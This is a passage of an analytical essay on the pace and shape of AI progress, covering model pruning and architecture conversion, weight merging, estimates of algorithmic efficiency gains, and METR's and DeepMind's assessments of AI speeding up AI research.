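These results understate how much the parts of a trained network depend on one another, because many of the tests are easy. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, removed a quarter of the layers from several models and then trained what was left of each on answers written by the intact version. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters kept nearly 90 percent of its original score on multiple-choice tests, but 63 percent on tasks where it had to write out a solution, such as mathematics and programming.

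The first figure also overstates how much the model retained, because guessing earns points on a multiple-choice test. If a model's score falls from 60 to 54 percent on questions with four options, it has kept 90 percent of its score. But guessing alone would score 25 percent, so the model's lead over guessing has shrunk from 35 points to 29, and it has kept only about 83 percent of what it knew.

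Shrestha and colleagues then retrained all the weights of the damaged models on school mathematics problems like those in the test. Llama's score rose from 0.9 percent to 51.5 percent, compared with 79.3 percent for the intact model. Qwen's rose from 2.1 percent to 65.2 percent, compared with 89.4 percent for the intact model.

Part of the problem was basic arithmetic. One damaged model reasoned correctly that 32 chickens laying 6 eggs a day produce 32 × 6 eggs, but then gave the answer as 364 instead of 192. Removing a single layer near the middle of Llama made it worse at sums like (7 + 5) − 6. Other models wrote programs with unmatched brackets after losing one layer. A few layers evidently do work that the rest of the network relies on and cannot easily replace.

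The retraining used little compute, on a single processor, so these experiments do not show that recovery is impossible. Minitron, a public model with half its layers removed, still did badly at arithmetic after about 94 billion tokens of further training. Its developers reported good results only after several more stages of training on selected data.

Training partly determines how much a model's parts depend on each other. In a standard mixture-of-experts model, the "experts" (separate blocks of parameters) tend to specialise in things like prepositions and punctuation, so nobody can cut out a useful set for mathematics. The Decoder's *Researchers train AI model that hits near-full performance* describes EMO, a 14-billion-parameter model trained so that all the tokens in a document draw on the same pool of experts. Its experts came to specialise in subjects such as medicine. With only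 32 of its 128 experts, EMO's performance fell by about one percentage point, and the full model did as well as an ordinary one otherwise trained the same way.

EMO's designers imposed a constraint that rewards modularity, and the model learned the boundaries between modules during training. Saltzer's warning suggests that the designers would have found it very hard to choose the right boundaries themselves.

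### From word pieces to bytes

Replacing a component is harder than deleting one, because the new part has to work with everything around it. Almost all language models read text in tokens rather than letter by letter, so they are poor at tasks such as spelling a word backwards. A model could instead read *bytes*, the units in which computers store text, with roughly one byte per letter.

LMU Munich's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) announced a method, published in *Nature* that October, for converting existing models from tokens to bytes with under 1 percent of the usual training. Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues had described the method in detail in *Bolmo* (2025), an earlier version of the work. They started from Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter Transformer, and kept all its layers. They added a small recurrent network in front of these layers to read bytes, and a component that groups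 the bytes into patches. The old layers process the patches as if they were tokens, and another small network turns the results back into bytes.

The conversion has two stages.

1. For 9.8 billion tokens, the old layers stay fixed while the new parts learn to imitate the components they replace.
2. For another 39.3 billion tokens, training adjusts the whole model, so the old layers can adapt to the new parts.

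Interdependence caused trouble even in this favourable case. An obvious way to train the new input network is to match its output directly to the old layers' original input, but it worked much better to run both through the first four old layers and match the results there. Two inputs that look similar can have quite different effects in later layers.

Another difficulty was deciding where to end a patch. The letters "cat" are a complete word in "cat!" but not in "catalogue". The old system for dividing text took account of what came next, but earlier byte models did not. Letting the new component look one byte ahead while reading a prompt removed most of the mismatch and substantially improved performance. Hanson expects details like this to matter, but the designers could find this one because they knew exactly what the old component did.

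The converted model, Bolmo, kept most of Olmo 3's abilities.

| Kind of test | Olmo 3 | Bolmo |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of characters | 56.0 | 75.1 |
| Programming | 39.5 | 40.7 |
| Mathematics | 55.3 | 48.9 |
| Multiple choice, science | 66.3 | 65.5 |
| Multiple choice, other subjects | 77.7 | 75.8 |
| General question answering | 72.4 | 70.9 |

The largest loss was in mathematics. Bolmo gained slightly in programming, but on one well-known test it solved 40.6 percent of problems at the first attempt, compared with 49.0 percent for Olmo 3, and did better only when it had 16 attempts. Minixhofer and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gap to the further training itself, because Olmo 3 also got worse when they trained it on the same data. That data included exercises about letters, which helped Bolmo with characters, but Olmo 3 was still worse than Bolmo at this after training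 on the same exercises.

The first stage was useful but not essential. When the researchers skipped it and trained everything together from the start, adding data to match the compute the first stage would have used, the result was slightly worse, and the gap narrowed as training went on. The new parts began with random weights, so ordinary training could fit them to the old layers without a separate first stage.

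*One Byte, One Token* (2026) describes a later, simpler method that converts a 27-billion-parameter model by cutting its vocabulary to the 256 possible bytes and continuing to train it, without grouping the bytes into patches.

### Cheaper attention

Attention is closer to the heart of the Transformer. The standard form uses an exponential function to turn matching scores into weights. Leaving out the step that makes the weights add up to 1, the result for a token with query q is the sum, over all earlier tokens, of

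exp(q · k) × v

where k and v are an earlier token's key and value. Every new query changes every term, so the model has to go through the whole text again. *Linear attention* replaces the exponential with a product of two separate functions, φ(q) · φ(k). Since φ(q) is the same in every term, the model can take it outside the sum and keep a single running total of φ(k) × v, to which each new token adds one term. This total is the fixed-size memory that makes linear attention cheap for long texts.

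Replacing a trained model's attention with linear attention does not work on its own, because the old weights suit the exponential used in the original attention. *Copy the Same, Distill the Difference* (2026) tested this on Transformers that process images. Copying the attention weights into the new form failed, but training the new attention to reproduce the old attention's outputs, a technique called *distillation*, closed most of the performance gap. The weights of the feed-forward networks could be copied directly.

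Some conversions lose much more performance than others. *Flexformer* (2026) converted RoBERTa, a 125-million-parameter language model, and recovered nearly all its performance on a set of classification tasks. *Degrees of Freedom for Linear Attention* (2025) converted GPT-2, and in the best case its loss in predicting the next token rose from 3.36 to 3.97, so the converted model gave the correct token, on average, a little over half the probability that the original did. The experiments differ in several ways, but the contrast resembles the one Shrestha and colleagues found, where the ability to choose between a few labels survived a crude replacement better than the ability to write text.

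#### Readjustment by training

Conversions like these weaken Hanson's inference that redesigns fail because a system's parts depend on each other. The parts of a trained network do depend on each other, and a new component at first breaks many of the connections between them. But training can then repair those connections automatically, just as it set the original weights, without anyone having to know what each adjustment is for. By contrast, if planners replaced New York's subway with another kind of transport, millions of people and firms would have to rearrange themselves around it over decades and at great expense. Evolution also has no quick way to readjust a whole body around a new organ.

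None of these models was redesigned from scratch, since Bolmo kept every layer of the old Transformer and the attention conversions kept the feed-forward networks. The old model also supplied the correct outputs to match, often layer by layer, as the old program does in a software port. A model with no predecessor to imitate has to learn from data alone.

### Why two models' weights rarely mix

Developers could combine the best parts of several models without retraining if a good part from one network worked in another. The simplest method is to average the weights of two models with the same architecture, but this usually fails when the models were trained separately, even if they do exactly the same thing.

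A tiny example shows why. Suppose two networks each calculate x − y for positive inputs, using two units.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | Reads x, counts +1 | Reads y, counts −1 | x − y |
| Network B | Reads y, counts −1 | Reads x, counts +1 | x − y |
| Average of A and B | Reads (x + y)/2, counts 0 | Reads (x + y)/2, counts 0 | 0 |

The networks differ only in the order of their units, yet their average always outputs zero. Ten units can be ordered in 3.6 million ways, and the layers of a language model have thousands of units. *Model Merging* (2026) calls these reorderings a primary obstacle to averaging.

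Averaging works much better when two models share part of their training. As *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) recounts, researchers trained a network part of the way, made two copies and finished training them separately. The loss almost always stayed low along the straight line between the copies, including at the midpoint, which is their average. By the time of the split, the units had settled into roles that both copies kept. Developers use this to combine several versions of one model that were each trained further in different ways, and the average is sometimes better than any of them. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) identifies a shared starting point as the most important condition. According to *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025), models with different origins first need their units matched up.

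Similarly, sexual reproduction can shuffle the genes of two parents because the parents share nearly all of their design, as Tooby and Cosmides argued. Yudkowsky compared AI projects to species that exchange no genes. He was wrong about ideas, which projects do exchange, but the comparison roughly holds for weights.

Even after a model has been converted to a new design, it can gain abilities from another model with the same origin. Olmo 3's developers had made a version with extra training in following instructions. Minixhofer and colleagues subtracted the original Olmo 3's weights from that version's and added the difference to the corresponding layers of Bolmo. Without further training, Bolmo's score on a test of following instructions rose from 31.1 to 67.4 percent, about the same as the 66.9 percent of the version that had received the extra training. This method does not work for every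 model, because the extra training sometimes changes the layers too much for them to fit the old input and output parts.

### Converting a model or starting again

Converting a trained model takes little training mainly because the model keeps what it has already learned. Bolmo scored 16.5 points higher on science questions than BLT, a byte model of similar size trained from scratch. This is weak evidence that Bolmo's architecture is better, since Bolmo inherited everything Olmo 3 had learned from a much larger effort. Minixhofer and colleagues think byte models had lagged behind because each new one had to start over, while ordinary models kept accumulating improvements in data and training.

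Yet the same feature makes conversion a poor way to obtain a very large gain. Suppose a new architecture learns ten times as efficiently as the old one. Training a model with it from scratch saves 90 percent of the compute, while converting an old model saves compute only on later training, because the old model has already done its slow learning. Most conversions aim only to match the old model while making it more efficient to run or adding one ability.

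Some researchers have tried to improve trained models by changing their design. One method is to run some of a model's layers twice, which adds computation but no parameters. *Training-Free Looped Transformers* (2026) reports improvements without retraining, on the reasoning that a middle layer that is safe to delete is also safe to repeat. *There Is No Free Loop* (Sukthanker and Cameron, 2026) reports a stricter test, which compared looped models with the same models trained identically without the loop, and with the best other use of the extra computation. Only the smallest looped model, with 0.8 billion parameters, beat both. At 4 and 9 billion parameters, the looped models did not even beat the unlooped ones.

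*Unlocking the Power of Loops in Pretrained LLMs with Loop Residuals* (2026) reached the opposite result by changing how repeated layers receive the outputs of earlier ones. Its looped models scored 10 to 38 percent higher in mathematics and programming than models with ordinary further training, including at sizes where Sukthanker and Cameron had found no benefit. If the new connections are responsible, whether looping works depends on a detail of how the layers are connected. The looped models also do more calculation per token, so the scores overstate their advantage.

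Diffusion language models allow a rough comparison between converting a trained model and training a new one from scratch. They start with a row of placeholders and fill them in over several passes, instead of writing one token at a time as ordinary models do. The Decoder's *ByteDance's "iLLaDA" is a diffusion language model that keeps up with Qwen2.5* gives average scores for three diffusion models and for the ordinary model that one of them was converted from.

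| Model | How its developers made it | Training tokens | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Ordinary model | 18 trillion | 63.3 |
| Dream 7B | Converted from Qwen2.5 | 0.6 trillion more | 61.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | Diffusion from scratch | 2.3 trillion | 51.1 |
| iLLaDA 8B | Diffusion from scratch | 12 trillion | 63.9 |

When new training was limited, conversion worked far better than training from scratch. Dream beat LLaDA by 10 points with about a quarter as much new training. With much more training, starting from scratch did slightly better, even though iLLaDA was trained on fewer tokens in total than Qwen2.5 and Dream combined. The models also differ in their data and training methods, and nobody has trained Dream on another 12 trillion tokens to see how much it would improve.

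For byte models, too, the larger claimed gains come from models trained from scratch. *From Tokens to Bytes I*, from the voice AI company Cartesia, reports that its byte-level design, trained this way, matches an open Transformer of 3 billion parameters with a tenth of the compute and data. That would be a compute-equivalent gain of 10, but the comparison is between two complete models, so the architecture may not account for all of the gain. Reading bytes is not enough by itself to produce such a gain. In the controlled comparison in *Byte Language Models* (2026), byte models did better than word-piece models of the same size, but worse for the same training compute. Besides reading bytes, Cartesia's network learns how to group them.

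Developers can combine the two approaches. Minixhofer and colleagues suggest converting existing models as a way to find, with little compute, byte-level designs that are worth training from scratch. They chose Bolmo's own design partly this way, using short runs of the first stage to test whether a candidate could imitate the old components. Such a test can rule out designs too weak to do so, but it is less suited to finding a design whose main advantage is learning something the old model never could.

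## What the record of AI progress shows about steps and speed

Researchers estimate how fast AI has improved by comparing models that many developers published over many years. The trends they find are useful evidence about speed, but they show little about whether progress came in a few large steps or many small ones.

### Estimating progress from published models

In the best-known estimate, Anson Ho and colleagues calculated in 2024 that language models used compute about 22,000 times as efficiently in 2023 as in 2012, a factor of about 2.5 a year. They credited this gain to better algorithms, meaning improvements in architecture, training methods and anything else that helps without adding parameters or data. Compute itself grew even more, by a factor of about ten million according to Gundlach and colleagues.

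Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, sets out the formula that Ho and colleagues fitted to published models:

L = E + A / (N × q_N)^α + B / (D × q_D)^β

L is the model's loss, E is the lowest loss any model could reach, N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training data. A, B, α and β are constants. The factors q_N and q_D represent the quality of the algorithms. If q_D doubles, a model learns as much from one billion tokens as it used to learn from two billion. Nobody can observe these factors directly, so Ho and colleagues assumed that each grows at a constant rate and looked for the rates that best fit the data.

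Whitfill objects that this assumes every developer in a given year has the same algorithms. In practice some have better algorithms than others, and developers decide how much data and compute to use after seeing how well their algorithms do in small trials. If the developers with the best algorithms also use the most data, the fit attributes some of the algorithms' gains to the data, and so underestimates algorithmic progress. But a developer who is already ahead may see less need to collect more data, in which case the fit overestimates algorithmic progress.

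The error could be large. Whitfill simulated a world in which algorithms improve by 45 percent a year. The method estimated 16.5 percent when better algorithms went with more data (a correlation of 0.5) and 93 percent when they went with less (−0.5). Compounded continuously over eleven years, the true rate gives a 140-fold gain, while the two estimates give about 6-fold and 28,000-fold gains. Whitfill warns that these numbers depend on the assumed variation in algorithms between developers.

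Some evidence suggests that the 22,000 is too high. When researchers hold the algorithms fixed and vary only the data, they find a β of about 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues' fit gave about 0.04. Whitfill tentatively concludes that Ho and colleagues overstated the rate of progress about ninefold. Cutting the yearly rate ninefold would shrink the total from 22,000 to about 3, which is hard to believe because Gundlach and colleagues measured an 8-fold advantage over an LSTM even with tiny models. Ho and colleagues attributed their low β to the size of the models in their data, and Whitfill accepts that the two estimates of β could differ for many reasons besides bias.

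Gundlach and colleagues based their estimate of 3,360, described earlier, on experiments instead of historical trends. They left out better ways of dividing text into tokens (a factor of 1.68) and better selection of data (a factor of at most 3) because both figures are very uncertain. Including them at full value would raise the total to about 17,000, not far below Ho and colleagues' figure. But these totals apply at the scale of compute used for leading models in 2023. For small models, Gundlach and colleagues put the whole gain at less than 100-fold, so no single number describes how much algorithms have improved.

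### Why a smooth trend does not reveal its causes

Ho and colleagues' trend is smooth because their formula assumes constant growth, so its smoothness is not evidence of gradual progress. Even raw data can look smooth after a single large discovery.

Suppose someone finds one improvement that makes models 32 times as efficient, and a fifth of developers adopt it each year. The typical efficiency of the field (the geometric mean) then doubles every year for five years. It would double just as fast if everyone adopted 70 separate 1 percent improvements each year, so the average doesn't show whether the progress came from one discovery or 350. Data on individual models could show this, because with a single discovery the models would fall into two groups, one 32 times as efficient as the other. But real models differ in so many other ways that such groups are hard to see. An improvement whose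 value grows with compute, as the Transformer's does, also produces a smooth trend, even if everyone adopts it at once.

A more recent change looks more like a step. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, looked for acceleration in four measures of capability and found it in three. Two separate straight lines fitted those three best, one for *reasoning models*, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, and one for all other models. The reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. However, developers made several changes within a few months. They had models write out their reasoning, used more reinforcement learning, and let models do more calculation for each answer. Epoch AI also found that, for any single measure, several other curves fitted about as well.

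### A leap in a test score

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every puzzle and the leading models scored under 1 percent. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100 percent, a result ARC Prize verified. It used a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models, and on the standard setup it scored 70.3 percent.

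The adapted setup therefore accounts for about 30 points of the difference between the two scores, with no change to the model's architecture or content. The rest of the rise could still come from steady improvement. A puzzle might, for example, take 20 steps, with a single wrong step meaning failure.

| Chance of an error at each step | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1% |
| 10% | 12% |
| 5% | 36% |
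| 2.5% | 60% |
| 1.25% | 78% |

A developer who halved the error rate every two months would go from the first row to the last in eight months, about the time between the two ARC-AGI-3 results. Each halving is the same proportional improvement, but the score stays near zero before the first row and then rises steeply, as in Yudkowsky's "one wrong number" curve. Real puzzles are more forgiving, since a player can often recover from a mistake. A sudden rise in a score is not enough to infer a sudden discovery, though the two ARC-AGI-3 scores do not establish that the underlying improvement was steady.

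To measure the speed of AI progress, researchers prefer an index that puts many tests of different difficulty on one scale, because the harder tests can still show improvement when models approach full marks on the easier ones.

### How quickly small steps add up

One hundred independent improvements that each raise efficiency by 5 percent produce a total gain of 1.05^100, or about 131-fold. People who found one a month would need more than eight years to reach that gain, while an AI that found one a day would need a little more than three months. Neither case includes a single step large enough for Hanson to object to, but the AI would change the world much faster.

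The total gain is smaller if the improvements overlap. If each one adds 5 percent of the *original* efficiency, 100 of them give only a 6-fold gain. Gundlach and colleagues found overlap among four changes to the Transformer. Overlap that strong would reduce the 131-fold gain to about 3-fold or 46-fold, depending on which of their two methods is used. Four changes are too few to show what would happen with a hundred, but the range shows that the total depends heavily on how much the improvements overlap.

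Improvements may also get harder to find. Suppose the first takes a week and each one after that takes 5 percent longer than the last. The hundredth then takes more than two years, and all hundred take about 50 years. But if each improvement also makes the AI 5 percent faster at research, the two effects cancel and all hundred take 100 weeks. If it makes the AI 6 percent faster, each improvement takes less time than the one before. A small difference in how much each improvement helps with the next can therefore determine whether progress slows down or speeds up.

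### Anthropic's acceleration

The most detailed evidence that AI is speeding up AI research is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's staff worked with Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data, including the test scores of unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

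METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI devised. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of METR's assessment, reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the data give 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

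METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI caused about 80 percent of it. On the simplest reading, without AI's help Anthropic would have been moving at about 1.2 times its old speed. Employees told METR that AI mostly assists them and does little of the most important work on its own, although they saw signs that this might soon change.

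There are good reasons for caution. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders must rely heavily on METR's judgement. METR also notes that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look faster by comparison, and that its index focuses on tasks that are easy to check.

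That last limit may matter a lot. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At OpenAI, the length of real tasks that AI could complete with 80 percent reliability grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than people had predicted from benchmarks. This gives a reason to doubt that twice the progress on the index means twice the progress in useful work, though it does not directly contradict METR's estimate, because Naam had little comparable data from Anthropic.

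#### One jump or a steeper slope

Anthropic's Mythos models, which are larger than its earlier ones, complicate the comparison. Anthropic placed the first public version, Mythos Preview, 5.8 points above the old trend on the index. At the old rate of 13.6 points a year, that is about five months of progress at once. Claude Opus 4.7, a later and smaller model, was only about 1 point above the trend.

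dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos followed by a line 1.63 times as steep as before. It fits quite well. METR's data do not fit a jump alone, but they allow a mixture, in which one larger model provides a step and faster research a steeper slope. If that is right, the lasting acceleration is smaller than the headline figure.

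#### From faster researchers to faster progress

Individual employees report much larger effects. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, those using the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence, because respondents put little effort into their answers and because a more productive individual does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

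Anthropic also reported that its contributors add eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. Thomas Kwa modeled what this implies for researchers' total output in a note for METR (2026). In the simplest version of his model, researchers divide their time between coding and other work in fixed proportions. If they spend a fraction β of their time coding, and AI makes coding eight times as fast, their total output rises by a factor of 8^β. Output therefore doubles for someone who spends a third of their time coding and rises by a factor of 2.8 for someone who spends half.

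People can shift their time once coding takes little effort, so Kwa also varied how easily coding and other work can substitute for each other. This hardly changes the result. But the model is built on the assumption that each added line of code is as useful as earlier ones, which is doubtful when AI lets people produce code with almost no effort.

Few experiments have directly measured how much time AI saves, and they are already old. In early 2025 METR found that software developers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39 percent. After a later study, METR thinks that AI probably saved developers time by early 2026. But it considers the new data very weak evidence of how much. It had cut developers' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who took part, and it could not reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once.

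#### What Anthropic has said

Anthropic's public estimates of how much AI speeds up its research rose during 2026. In August it wrote that AI had made its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic called a speed-up above 2 plausible in a private version of the same document, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. Anthropic later published a figure of 1.7, based on fewer unreleased models than METR included. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

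Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted many of METR's conclusions and wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI is speeding up research. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions, partly on the grounds that the redacted details could show other developers how to go faster. This implies that Anthropic thinks other companies could copy what is speeding up its work.

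### Google DeepMind's different answer

In October 2026 Google DeepMind found no significant acceleration of its AI research, according to the safety report for its model *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). The Russian technology site iXBT (2026) gives the main figures in *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ*. DeepMind surveyed 12 senior managers and specialists. AI wrote more than 75 percent of the company's production code, but people still had to correct or contribute to about 88 percent of changes. The share of changes that staff handed over entirely to AI rose from 7.5 percent in April to 11.9 percent in September.

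DeepMind's own index, built from 92 tests, rose by 0.118 points a month after 1 April 2026, compared with 0.091 before. That is 30 percent faster, but the difference was not statistically significant. Gemini 4 Argon was above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more compute and investment.

DeepMind's finding of "no significant acceleration" is compatible with some acceleration. An increase of 30 percent over a few months is hard to distinguish from chance, and it is at the bottom of the range METR considered plausible for Anthropic. The two companies may differ, since Anthropic's staff may use AI more, but the measurements are too imprecise to rule out similar speed-ups.

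Six weeks later DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a more enthusiastic account. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains. Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* adds that he credited it with faster development as well as better performance.

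This is partly a matter of definition. AI that writes most of a company's code is helping to build its successor even if progress doesn't speed up, because researchers may need more and more help to maintain the same pace. Kavukcuoglu also made his remarks after DeepMind had released several newer models, so things may have changed since October. But neither article includes a measurement from him, and the head of a company competing for customers has an interest in describing its progress this way. The October figures deserve more weight until DeepMind publishes new ones.

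### Whether experiments need more compute than AI can save

AI can write code and suggest ideas much faster than people, but finding out which ideas work still requires training models. If the supply of chips limits these experiments, faster thinking may not speed up progress much.

A simple example shows how tight the limit could be. Suppose a research project takes ten days, five for thinking and coding and five for running the experiment. An AI that did the first half instantly would only double the speed. Economists use a more general formula:

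speed of research = (½ T^r + ½ C^r)^(1/r)

T is the amount of thinking, C is the compute for experiments, and both start at 1. The number r describes how well one can replace the other. The example above corresponds to r = −1. If C stays at 1, the results are as follows.

| How well thinking replaces compute | Speed with 10 times the thinking | Speed with 100 times the thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Poorly (r = −1) | 1.8 | 2.0 |
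| Moderately (r close to 0) | 3.2 | 10 |
| Well (r = 0.5) | 4.3 | 30 |

With modest amounts of AI help, the three cases look fairly similar, so it is hard to tell from present data which one applies. If Anthropic's employees were 12 times as productive, the first row's formula would predict an overall speed-up of 1.85, close to what METR measured. But if they had overestimated threefold and were only 4 times as productive, the second row's formula would predict exactly 2.

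The best argument for a limit is that results from small models may not hold for large ones, as the controlled experiments showed. If leading models keep growing as fast as the supply of compute, the compute needed for each realistic experiment grows at the same rate, and a laboratory can never run more such experiments than before. METR's staff had expected little acceleration, because research gives diminishing returns and progress had depended heavily on increases in compute.

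The best reply is that better thinking changes how much compute each experiment needs and how much researchers learn from it. Researchers with more help can catch errors before a run starts, stop bad runs early and choose more informative tests. If a better algorithm halves the compute needed to train a model of a given quality, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments at that quality on the same chips. A company can also move some chips from serving customers to research if it thinks the research is worth more.

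METR found no sign that a shortage of compute for experiments would stop further progress at Anthropic in the next 12 months. It was not confident in this, since its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study, and Anthropic redacted the details. METR also found that training compute did not grow faster, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because a company can increase its compute for experiments separately. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes the assessment to mean that there is no clear bottleneck and that simple extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. The evidence supports him better on the near future than on what happens after a tenfold or hundredfold increase in thinking, where the rows of the table differ.

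So far the speed-up is nowhere near enough for one company to pull far ahead of the rest within weeks, as in a local explosion. If Anthropic makes two years of progress in a year and a rival makes 1.3, the gap widens by about eight months each year. That could still determine which company leads. The gap would become much larger only if the speed-up kept growing and the rival could not learn the same methods in the meantime.
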